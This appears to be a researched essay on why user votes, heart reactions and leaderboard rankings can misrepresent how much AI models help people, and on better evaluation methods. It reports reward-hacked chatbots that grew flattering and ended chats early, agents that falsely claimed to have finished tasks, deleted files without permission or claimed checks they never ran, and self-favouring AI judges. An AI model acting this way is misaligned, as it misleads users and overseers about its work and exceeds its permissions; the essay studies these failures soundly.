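Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the greatest weight on hearts replied with one farewell after another. In another conversation, a heart-optimised version answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting.

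The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts people gave. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more. But Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

It is hard to say how much users lost. The helpfulness score predicts annotators' choices, and such scores have no natural zero, so a 16% fall has no obvious meaning. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may well be part of the help. But even in the version that won the most hearts, more than 99.8% of messages got none, so hearts provide very little information about how most answers went.

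The average length of answers changed by at most 2%, so correcting for length would not have revealed the problem. The researchers limited the damage by trying several weights and watching for odd behaviour. They suggest that developers could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

### A model tuned for Arena

Companies can also pursue approval by choosing which model to enter in a ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

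Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

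When Arena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Those features therefore seem to explain a small part of its lead over the released version, and the rest could have come from its tone, emoticons or better answers. The two versions' scores may also have been closer than a drop of 30 places suggests, because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. The released version did fairly well by another measure, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

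No one has reported whether the experimental version helped people more or less than the released one. But anyone who picked Llama 4 for its rank was clearly harmed, because they received a different model from the one that was ranked.

### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's main site in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 in Arena's image ranking. Google had ten on the main site between January and March. A company could test several versions anonymously and release only the one that scored best.

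Luck accounts for part of the winner's score. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical and each score had a standard error of 6 points, the top one would have looked about 12 points better than it was. This advantage fades as new votes come in, unlike one due to real differences between versions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree about the size of the effect. The paper gives two simulated estimates that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. Arena replies that these numbers depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated versions' scores. Its own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive. Luck alone would produce an effect of about that size. Judging by the intervals in Arena's recent tables, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of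 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site, entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena points out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. But with intervals this wide, a company that publishes the better of two scores still gains about six points on average. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly too large to attribute to chance.

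Arena's more fundamental defence is that the site exists to find the version people like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps companies "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Suppose the 27 versions' true scores with voters have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score again has a standard error of 6. The winner would appear about 42 points better than the average version, and about 38 of those points would be real and remain however many new votes were collected. Arena is therefore right that testing finds models that people prefer. Whether those models also help people more depends on the same ρ as in the best-of-16 calculation. If ρ were 0.2 among these versions, the winner would be 1.9 standard deviations above average at winning votes but only about 0.4 above average at helping people.

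### Who gets Arena's data, and what it is worth

Companies whose models appear in more battles see more of the public's requests and can use them in training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Arena objects that the paper puts open models at only 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics show 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper estimates 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for less open models whose weights anyone can download, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

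The researchers and Arena also disagree about whether all companies had the same opportunities. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and say that testing many versions was an unstated policy for favoured companies. Arena says that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking. Arena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

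To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. For each request, GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

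| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a higher win rate there doesn't show that a model would do better with Arena's voters. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that figure describes existing models and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena's data. Similarly, hearts predicted something different once Meta had trained for them.

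The experiment also can't rule out that the improvement was real. Training on real people's requests may make a model more useful for similar requests, which an exam like MMLU wouldn't measure. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with specific requests, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the requests people made while it was still in battles. In a simulation with four models, where the kinds of requests changed halfway through, removing one model at that point changed the ranking of the others.

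### How Arena's rules have changed

Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, makes these commitments:

- Any developer may test several versions of a model before release, as far as capacity allows.
- If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.
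- A company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and must make it available within two weeks of the score. Otherwise Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version.
- Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

The second rule covers more models than Arena first proposed. In 2025, Arena planned to label scores as provisional only when a company had tested more than ten models at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current policy applies to any anonymous test but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

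Arena has not accepted the researchers' two strictest proposals, which were to publish every private version's score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies still receive private results and may withdraw a model during testing. Arena also gives them the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

Requiring identical models should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, and collecting new votes removes the advantage due to luck. But a company can still test any number of versions and choose the one voters like best.

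### Warning signs

A developer has reason to worry when a new version wins more comparisons but doesn't get more answers right or help people finish more tasks. Confirming the lack of improvement takes a fairly large test. If two versions each answer 200 questions and get about 70% right, the margin of error on the difference is nine percentage points, so the versions could appear equal even if the new one were really better or seriously worse. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 1,800 questions per version, or fewer if both answer the same ones.

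Raters may also be missing more mistakes than before. To check, a developer can collect answers from the old and new versions that experts have found to be wrong, mix them into the raters' ordinary work and measure what share of each version's wrong answers the raters accept. If they accept a larger share of the new version's, its win rate may be higher because its mistakes are harder to spot.

Repeat errors are another sign. If people like the new instructions for fixing a tap but just as many come back to say they are stuck at step four, the instructions haven't improved where it matters. A fall in such messages is harder to interpret. Meta's chatbots trained to win heart reactions asked fewer questions and ended conversations sooner, which could reduce complaints whether or not people had got the help they wanted.

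The developer should also check where its evidence comes from, because votes, thumbs ratings and the number of returning users can all rise when a model becomes more flattering. Agreement among these measures is therefore weaker evidence of helpfulness than it seems.

If a version of a model wins more comparisons but is equally accurate, it may be clearer or more pleasant, and users can reasonably value that. The case for not releasing it is much stronger if raters also miss more of its mistakes, or if people keep coming back with the problem it was supposed to solve.

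## Collecting evidence closer to measured help

A developer who doubts that votes reflect helpfulness can ask people later what they think, watch what they do with an answer, or run a trial. Each method comes closer to measuring help than the one before, but also tends to take longer or cost more. A developer can combine any of them with votes.

### Asking people once they know what happened

The simplest change is to ask for feedback later. A company that gives advice on fixing a dripping tap could write to people a week later and ask whether the tap still drips. People can answer that more reliably than they can say whether the advice was helpful.

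Each message costs almost nothing, but most people won't reply. Suppose 10% of those who fixed their tap reply, compared with 30% of those who failed, because they are annoyed. In the invented example, 40% of people succeeded with Guide A and 70% with Guide B, but among those who reply, the success rates would be 18% and 44%. Both are far too low, but Guide B still ranks higher, and it always will as long as the choice of guide doesn't change how likely successful or unsuccessful people are to reply. The order can change if, for instance, one guide ends with a request for feedback that only satisfied readers act on.

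Training needs thousands of judgements, and a developer can't wait weeks for each round of them. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences of advice and showing them to evaluators before they judge it. Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop can run two extra screens. One assistant says yes, and another says that the product page doesn't specify this and the shopper should ask. Many raters would prefer the clear yes, but probably fewer would after reading that the shopper bought the laptop and the second screen didn't work.

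The researchers tested the method in experiments with people and in simulations of three tasks where an AI system acts as a consultant. Users ended up significantly better off than with ordinary RLHF, and their satisfaction remained high. There was some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another. Simulation has an advantage over real use because an evaluator can see how both answers turn out.

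The simulation has to include whatever makes the advice fail. Suppose 60% of dripping taps have a cartridge, and Guide A works for 76% of people with a washer but only 16% of those with a cartridge, which gives the overall 40%. Guide B works for 70% of people with either kind. If the simulator gives everyone a washer, Guide A looks better, by 76% to 70%. Guide B wins once slightly more than 10% of the simulated people have a cartridge. A crude simulation that includes the problem can therefore be more reliable than a detailed one that leaves it out.

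The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture situations where consequences develop over many stages. Advice about a quarrel is probably one of these, since the simulator would have to predict how the other person reacts and how the user then responds.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

Developers usually reward each reply on its own. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a rater comparing a question with a finished draft sees that only the draft completes the task.

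*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to reward a reply for what it contributes to the rest of the conversation. The researchers simulate how the conversation might continue after each reply, estimate how well it would go, and use that estimate as the reward when training the model.

Suppose someone wants a speech for a colleague's retirement. If the model writes a draft immediately, the simulated user spends five more turns correcting it and gets a speech worth 7 out of 10. If the model first asks what the colleague is like, the user needs three more turns and the speech is worth 8. A developer who deducts half a point for each of those turns would give the immediate draft a reward of 4.5 and the question 6.5. A rater who saw only the first replies might well choose the draft.

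On three tasks, including writing documents, the model performed 18.5% better than the models it was compared with, and AI judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%.

The time saved is the most informative of these results, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A task that used to take 20 minutes would take about 18. But saving time only helps if the finished work is just as good. Satisfaction is still an opinion, though people can base it on a whole conversation rather than one reply.

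The method also depends on how realistic the simulated users are. Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do with a medical assistant. A simulated user may answer ten questions when a real one would leave after three. Only a test with real people, like the one in the CollabLLM study, can show whether the trained model helps them.

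### Signals from real sessions

Developers can also learn from people who are doing their own work. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking of AI agents based on what happens when people use them on its site. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code, 10.8% research and 9.1% creating documents. Arena assigns each session a model at random, without telling the user which one, rather than asking the user to compare two answers.

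An agent has several parts, including its tools, its standing instructions and an orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to use. Arena designed its method so that it could choose each part at random and independently, which would let it estimate how much each one contributes. So far it has ranked only orchestrators. At launch, it used five signals:

| Signal | What Arena counts | What it depends on |
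|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User's opinion |
| Praise against complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumber complaints | User's opinion, and how Arena classifies messages |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User's opinion, and how Arena classifies messages |
| Error recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover after its own mistake | The computer's response, and whose fault the error was |
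| Invented tool calls | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | The record of the session |

Someone or something has to decide which messages count as praise, complaints or corrections. With this many tasks, Arena presumably uses software, which will misread some messages, such as a sarcastic "great, thanks". The last two signals don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but they are further from the user's goal, because an agent can run every command without error and still build the wrong thing.

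For each signal, Arena estimates a model's average result and subtracts the average across all the models:

$$\text{effect of model } m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{Y}_k$$

Here Ȳ_m is the average outcome of sessions with model m, and K is the number of models. Because Arena assigns models at random, a large enough difference should come from the models. The ranking gives recent sessions more weight so it stays current as things change.

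Suppose three models have approval rates of 70%, 60% and 50% across tasks. Their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If Arena had assigned them to 60%, 30% and 10% of sessions, the overall approval rate would be 65%, but the best model's effect would still be +10 because each model counts equally in the average. If a fourth model with an 80% approval rate joins, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls to +5, even though its approval rate is still 70%.

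Arena then averages the effects across the signals. In its ranking of 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a "net improvement" of 12.19%, at $1.78 per task. This figure combines several signals, so it doesn't mean that users completed 12% more tasks.

Random assignment doesn't make every comparison fair. Steerability only covers sessions where the user corrected the agent, and the model affects which sessions those are. Suppose one model makes 80 easy mistakes and 20 hard ones, then fixes all the easy ones and half the hard ones, for a score of 90%. A second model avoids the easy mistakes, makes the same 20 hard ones and also fixes half. It scores 50%, although its users had far less trouble. Approval clicks have a similar weakness if a model's manner affects who clicks.

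Arena revised the method on 18 November 2026. It removed the signal for invented tool calls and now lists four signals with equal weight, so signals based on users' opinions make up three-quarters of the score, up from three-fifths.

The choice of signals can change which model looks best to buy. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered about 1.06 million sessions by 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same "Max" setting. But on task completion alone, Sonnet was slightly ahead, 1,346 to 1,338. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so someone who cares mainly about whether users confirm that the job is done has little reason to pay about four times as much for Fable.

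Ordinary votes also seem to become more informative when people see the work. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operated computers. People's choices depended mainly on whether an agent did the task correctly. People also favoured agents that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when other agents completed about as much.

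### Agents that falsely claim to have finished

Users can't always see the result, so they may approve a task only because they believed what the agent told them. Suppose an honest agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks and admits failing the other 30. Another agent finishes only 65 but claims to have finished all 100, and users notice half of the 35 false claims. If users approve every task they believe is finished, they approve 70% of the honest agent's tasks and about 82% of the other agent's.

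In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to measure this kind of failure, comparing 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. The index covers unauthorised actions, where an agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions, and false attribution, where it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. It also covers "deceptive completion", where the agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. Arena reports that newer models do better, but even the leading ones have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

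The index addresses the problem Lang and colleagues described, in which raters prefer a log that hides an error. Session records can show whether a test ran, whatever the agent told the user. But if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes old drafts, a person or an AI judge has to decide whether the request covered that.

The index measures honesty and restraint, not how much the agent gets done, so an agent that did nothing and always admitted it would have a perfect record. A developer should therefore compare these failures with completion rates and check some of the completed tasks itself.

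### What a trial costs

A randomised trial comes closest to measured help. Trials of short tasks can be inexpensive, although cost is the usual objection. Balepur and colleagues spent about $4,000 on Planorama's 4,388 attempts, or about 91 cents each. That total also covered the users' comparisons. The true cost was higher, because some users received course credit instead of money, and the figure probably leaves out the researchers' time.

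A trial's cost depends mostly on how long each task takes and how small a difference the developer wants to detect. The table assumes that one version works for 60% of people, each person does one task, and the developer wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

| Success rate of the other version | People needed per version | Total at 91 cents per task | Total for two-hour tasks at $50 an hour |
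|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | $150 | $16,000 |
| 70% | 350 | $640 | $70,000 |
| 65% | 1,470 | $2,700 | $290,000 |

These numbers are higher than the 27 users per plan needed to rank two plans correctly 95% of the time, because a significance test is a stricter standard. Adding a group that gets no answer would raise the costs by half.

At Planorama's rate, trying out both answers in each of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic collected for its early models would have cost about $215,000. A single attempt is weak evidence about an answer, but a reward model could still learn from many noisy results, as it does from noisy votes. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for never measuring outcomes on tasks that take a few minutes, though a developer can probably afford only occasional trials of tasks that take professionals hours.

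A trial can still mislead if the developer measures the wrong outcome. In a test of homework help, students who get complete solutions will probably finish faster than students who get hints. If the goal is for students to pass an exam without the assistant, the developer should test both groups later without it.

### Rubrics and answers that software can check

Developers can't run a trial for every answer during training, so they need signals they can compute quickly, such as automatic checks for maths and code or rubrics for other requests.

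A correct answer can still fail to help, as some correct plans did on Planorama. Code can pass every test and still be too tangled for its owner to change. Rewarding only correctness doesn't train a model to make its answers easy to use.

A rubric can include some of these qualities, but only if its author thinks of them. Suppose a rubric for tap repairs gives one point each for turning off the water, listing the tools and putting the steps in order, plus two for telling the reader to check what kind of tap they have. Guide B gets 5 points and Guide A gets 3. If the author has never heard of ceramic cartridges and leaves out the last item, both guides get 3. A developer who then breaks the tie with votes will choose Guide A.

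Outcome studies can show developers which items a rubric is missing. Once a small trial shows that people get stuck at step four of the instructions, the developer can add an item about checking the tap and use it to grade thousands of answers. Rubrics are also easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, because the developer can see which item an answer failed.

Which answer wins can also depend on how a developer combines rubric scores with preferences. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for preference and 0.4 on the rubric, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60 because its high preference score makes up for its low rubric score. If the developer instead requires at least 0.6 on the rubric before considering preferences, the second answer wins. A minimum like this makes sense for things users can't do without, such as a warning to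 turn off the water.

In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on a combination of preferences and rubrics, using five million votes from its own site. With this training, FLUX.2-dev reached second place in Arena's live ranking of image generators, and Ideogram 4 overtook every publicly listed open-source model. The combination helped the models win votes, but because Arena's users both supplied the training data and judged the results, these ranks can't show whether the images were more useful, for example to someone who needed a diagram with correctly spelled labels.

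### AI judges in place of people

Many rubrics depend on an AI judge, and developers also use AI judges to choose between answers directly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judging as a dominant approach to automated evaluation, used to train models, build rankings and control quality. AI judges are fast and cheap, but they can favour their own answers.

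In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answer over a rival's half the time, and the 70% applied to this pair, the model would choose its own answer 85% of the time as judge. On Arena's scale, that would turn a tie into a lead of about 300 points, far more than the 39 points between first and 22nd place in Arena's November table.

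Some of this gap may not be favouritism, because a judge's own answer may really be better in a way that people missed. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing judges' verdicts with trusted reference judgements. If a judge scores its own answer 8 and a rival's 6, and the reference scores are the same, there is no sign of bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a flaw in the usual method distorts measurements of self-preference, and that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. A model's errors can look like self-preference. If it gets a sum wrong, then when judging it will probably approve the same wrong result, whoever wrote the answer. Arena's figure compares judges with voters, so it shows how poorly a judge can substitute for voters, but not how much of the difference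 is due to the judge's mistakes.

A developer can avoid the worst of this by never letting a model judge its own answers, though a judge may still favour models trained on text it wrote. Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, so Balepur and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair of plans in both orders and counted a preference only if it chose the same plan both times. These precautions make a judge more consistent, but GPT-4o still picked the plan that helped people in fewer than 60% of pairs.

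Arena also uses a kind of automated judge. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena's AutoEval rankings, introduced in July 2026, come from reward models based on millions of users' preferences. The reward models can estimate how people will vote on a new model before many have voted, but even perfect estimates would have the same faults as the votes.

### How to choose a signal

Which of these signals a developer should use depends on what people are trying to do. It can work this out for one kind of request at a time:

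1. **Name the user's goal.** "A good answer about taps" is too vague to test, while "the tap has stopped dripping and is still dry a week later" is specific enough.
2. **Ask whether anyone can check the goal, and when.** A computer may be able to check it in seconds, or the user may know after an hour or a month. For some goals, only the user can say.
3. **Run a small outcome study.** The developer collects people's preferences between pairs of answers, then randomly assigns other people to use one of the answers or none, and records the results.
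4. **Measure how well preferences predict the results.** The developer does the same for cheap alternatives such as a rubric, an AI judge or a rating after use.
5. **Choose or combine signals, then repeat the study after training.** A signal that predicted results before training may stop doing so once a model has learned to raise it, as happened with the hearts in Meta's chatbot.

For the fourth step, the developer can fit the same kind of formula that it uses for reward models:

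$$P(A \text{ helps more than } B) = \sigma(w_1 \times \text{lead in votes} + w_2 \times \text{lead on the rubric})$$

If w₁ is close to zero, votes tell the developer little about this outcome beyond what the rubric provides. The developer should test the weights on pairs not used to fit them. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on how often a signal picks the better answer is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a useless signal but too large to distinguish between two fairly good ones. The results for individual answers are also noisy, so even a perfect signal would not match them all.

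#### A coding assistant

Suppose a company wants to improve an assistant that fixes bugs. The user wants a program that works and that they can still understand next month. Software can check in seconds whether the program works, but checking whether the user still understands it takes longer and depends on the person.

The company collects 120 pairs of bug fixes and has programmers vote on each pair after reading both fixes. It then randomly assigns other programmers to finish a task with one of the two fixes, and records how long they take and whether the program passes hidden tests. A third group votes after running both fixes. Suppose votes after reading pick the more helpful fix 55% of the time, votes after running 70%, and the assistant's ordinary automated tests 75%. The margin of error is about nine points, so votes after reading may be no better than guessing, while the other two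 signals are clearly better.

The company could then require every fix to pass the tests, and choose among those that pass using votes from people who have run the code. It should keep some tests out of training, since a model can learn to write code that passes the tests it trains on without solving the user's problem.

Data from real use can cover what the study misses. Arena's Agent Mode can already submit changes to a user's project on GitHub, a code-hosting site, where the user reviews them before accepting. A company with a similar feature could record how often users accept a change and how often they undo it within a month. Before buying another company's model, it could also consult Arena's Code category, which Arena says covers sessions where users asked an agent to write or debug code, automate workflows or analyse data.

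#### A request for consolation

Suppose someone writes that their dog has died and they can't sleep. They probably want to feel less alone. There is no answer key to check the reply against, and only they can say whether it worked. Their feeling is much of the help they came for, not only a proxy for it.

The developer should therefore give people's own judgements far more weight than it does for code. But asking a grieving person to compare two replies would be unkind, and a hired rater who isn't grieving can only guess which would comfort them. A better method would be to assign versions of the model at random and, with people's consent, ask one short question at the end of the conversation and another the next day. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in average ratings would take about 250 people per version.

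The second question matters because comfort can fade. People might rate how they feel at 7.5 out of 10 right after talking to one version and 7.0 after the other, but at 5.5 and 6.5 the next day. Training on the ratings from the end of the conversation would then favour the first version, even though people felt better the next day after talking to the second. If the two sets of ratings usually rank the versions the same way, the developer can rely on the earlier ones, which are much easier to collect.

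A short rubric can cover what the person's rating might miss. A reply should not invent facts about how the dog died, and it should point someone who may be in danger towards urgent help. A longer rubric would probably do harm by making every reply sound the same.

Arena's Chat category includes questions about personal life, but its combined score is a poor measure of how well a chatbot consoles people, because a quarter of it measures how well an agent recovers from failed computer commands. Praise is more relevant, but some people will thank a chatbot out of politeness. Frequent return visits are also ambiguous, since a person may come back every night because the conversations help or because they have stopped talking to their friends. The developer can ask about this directly in the follow-up.
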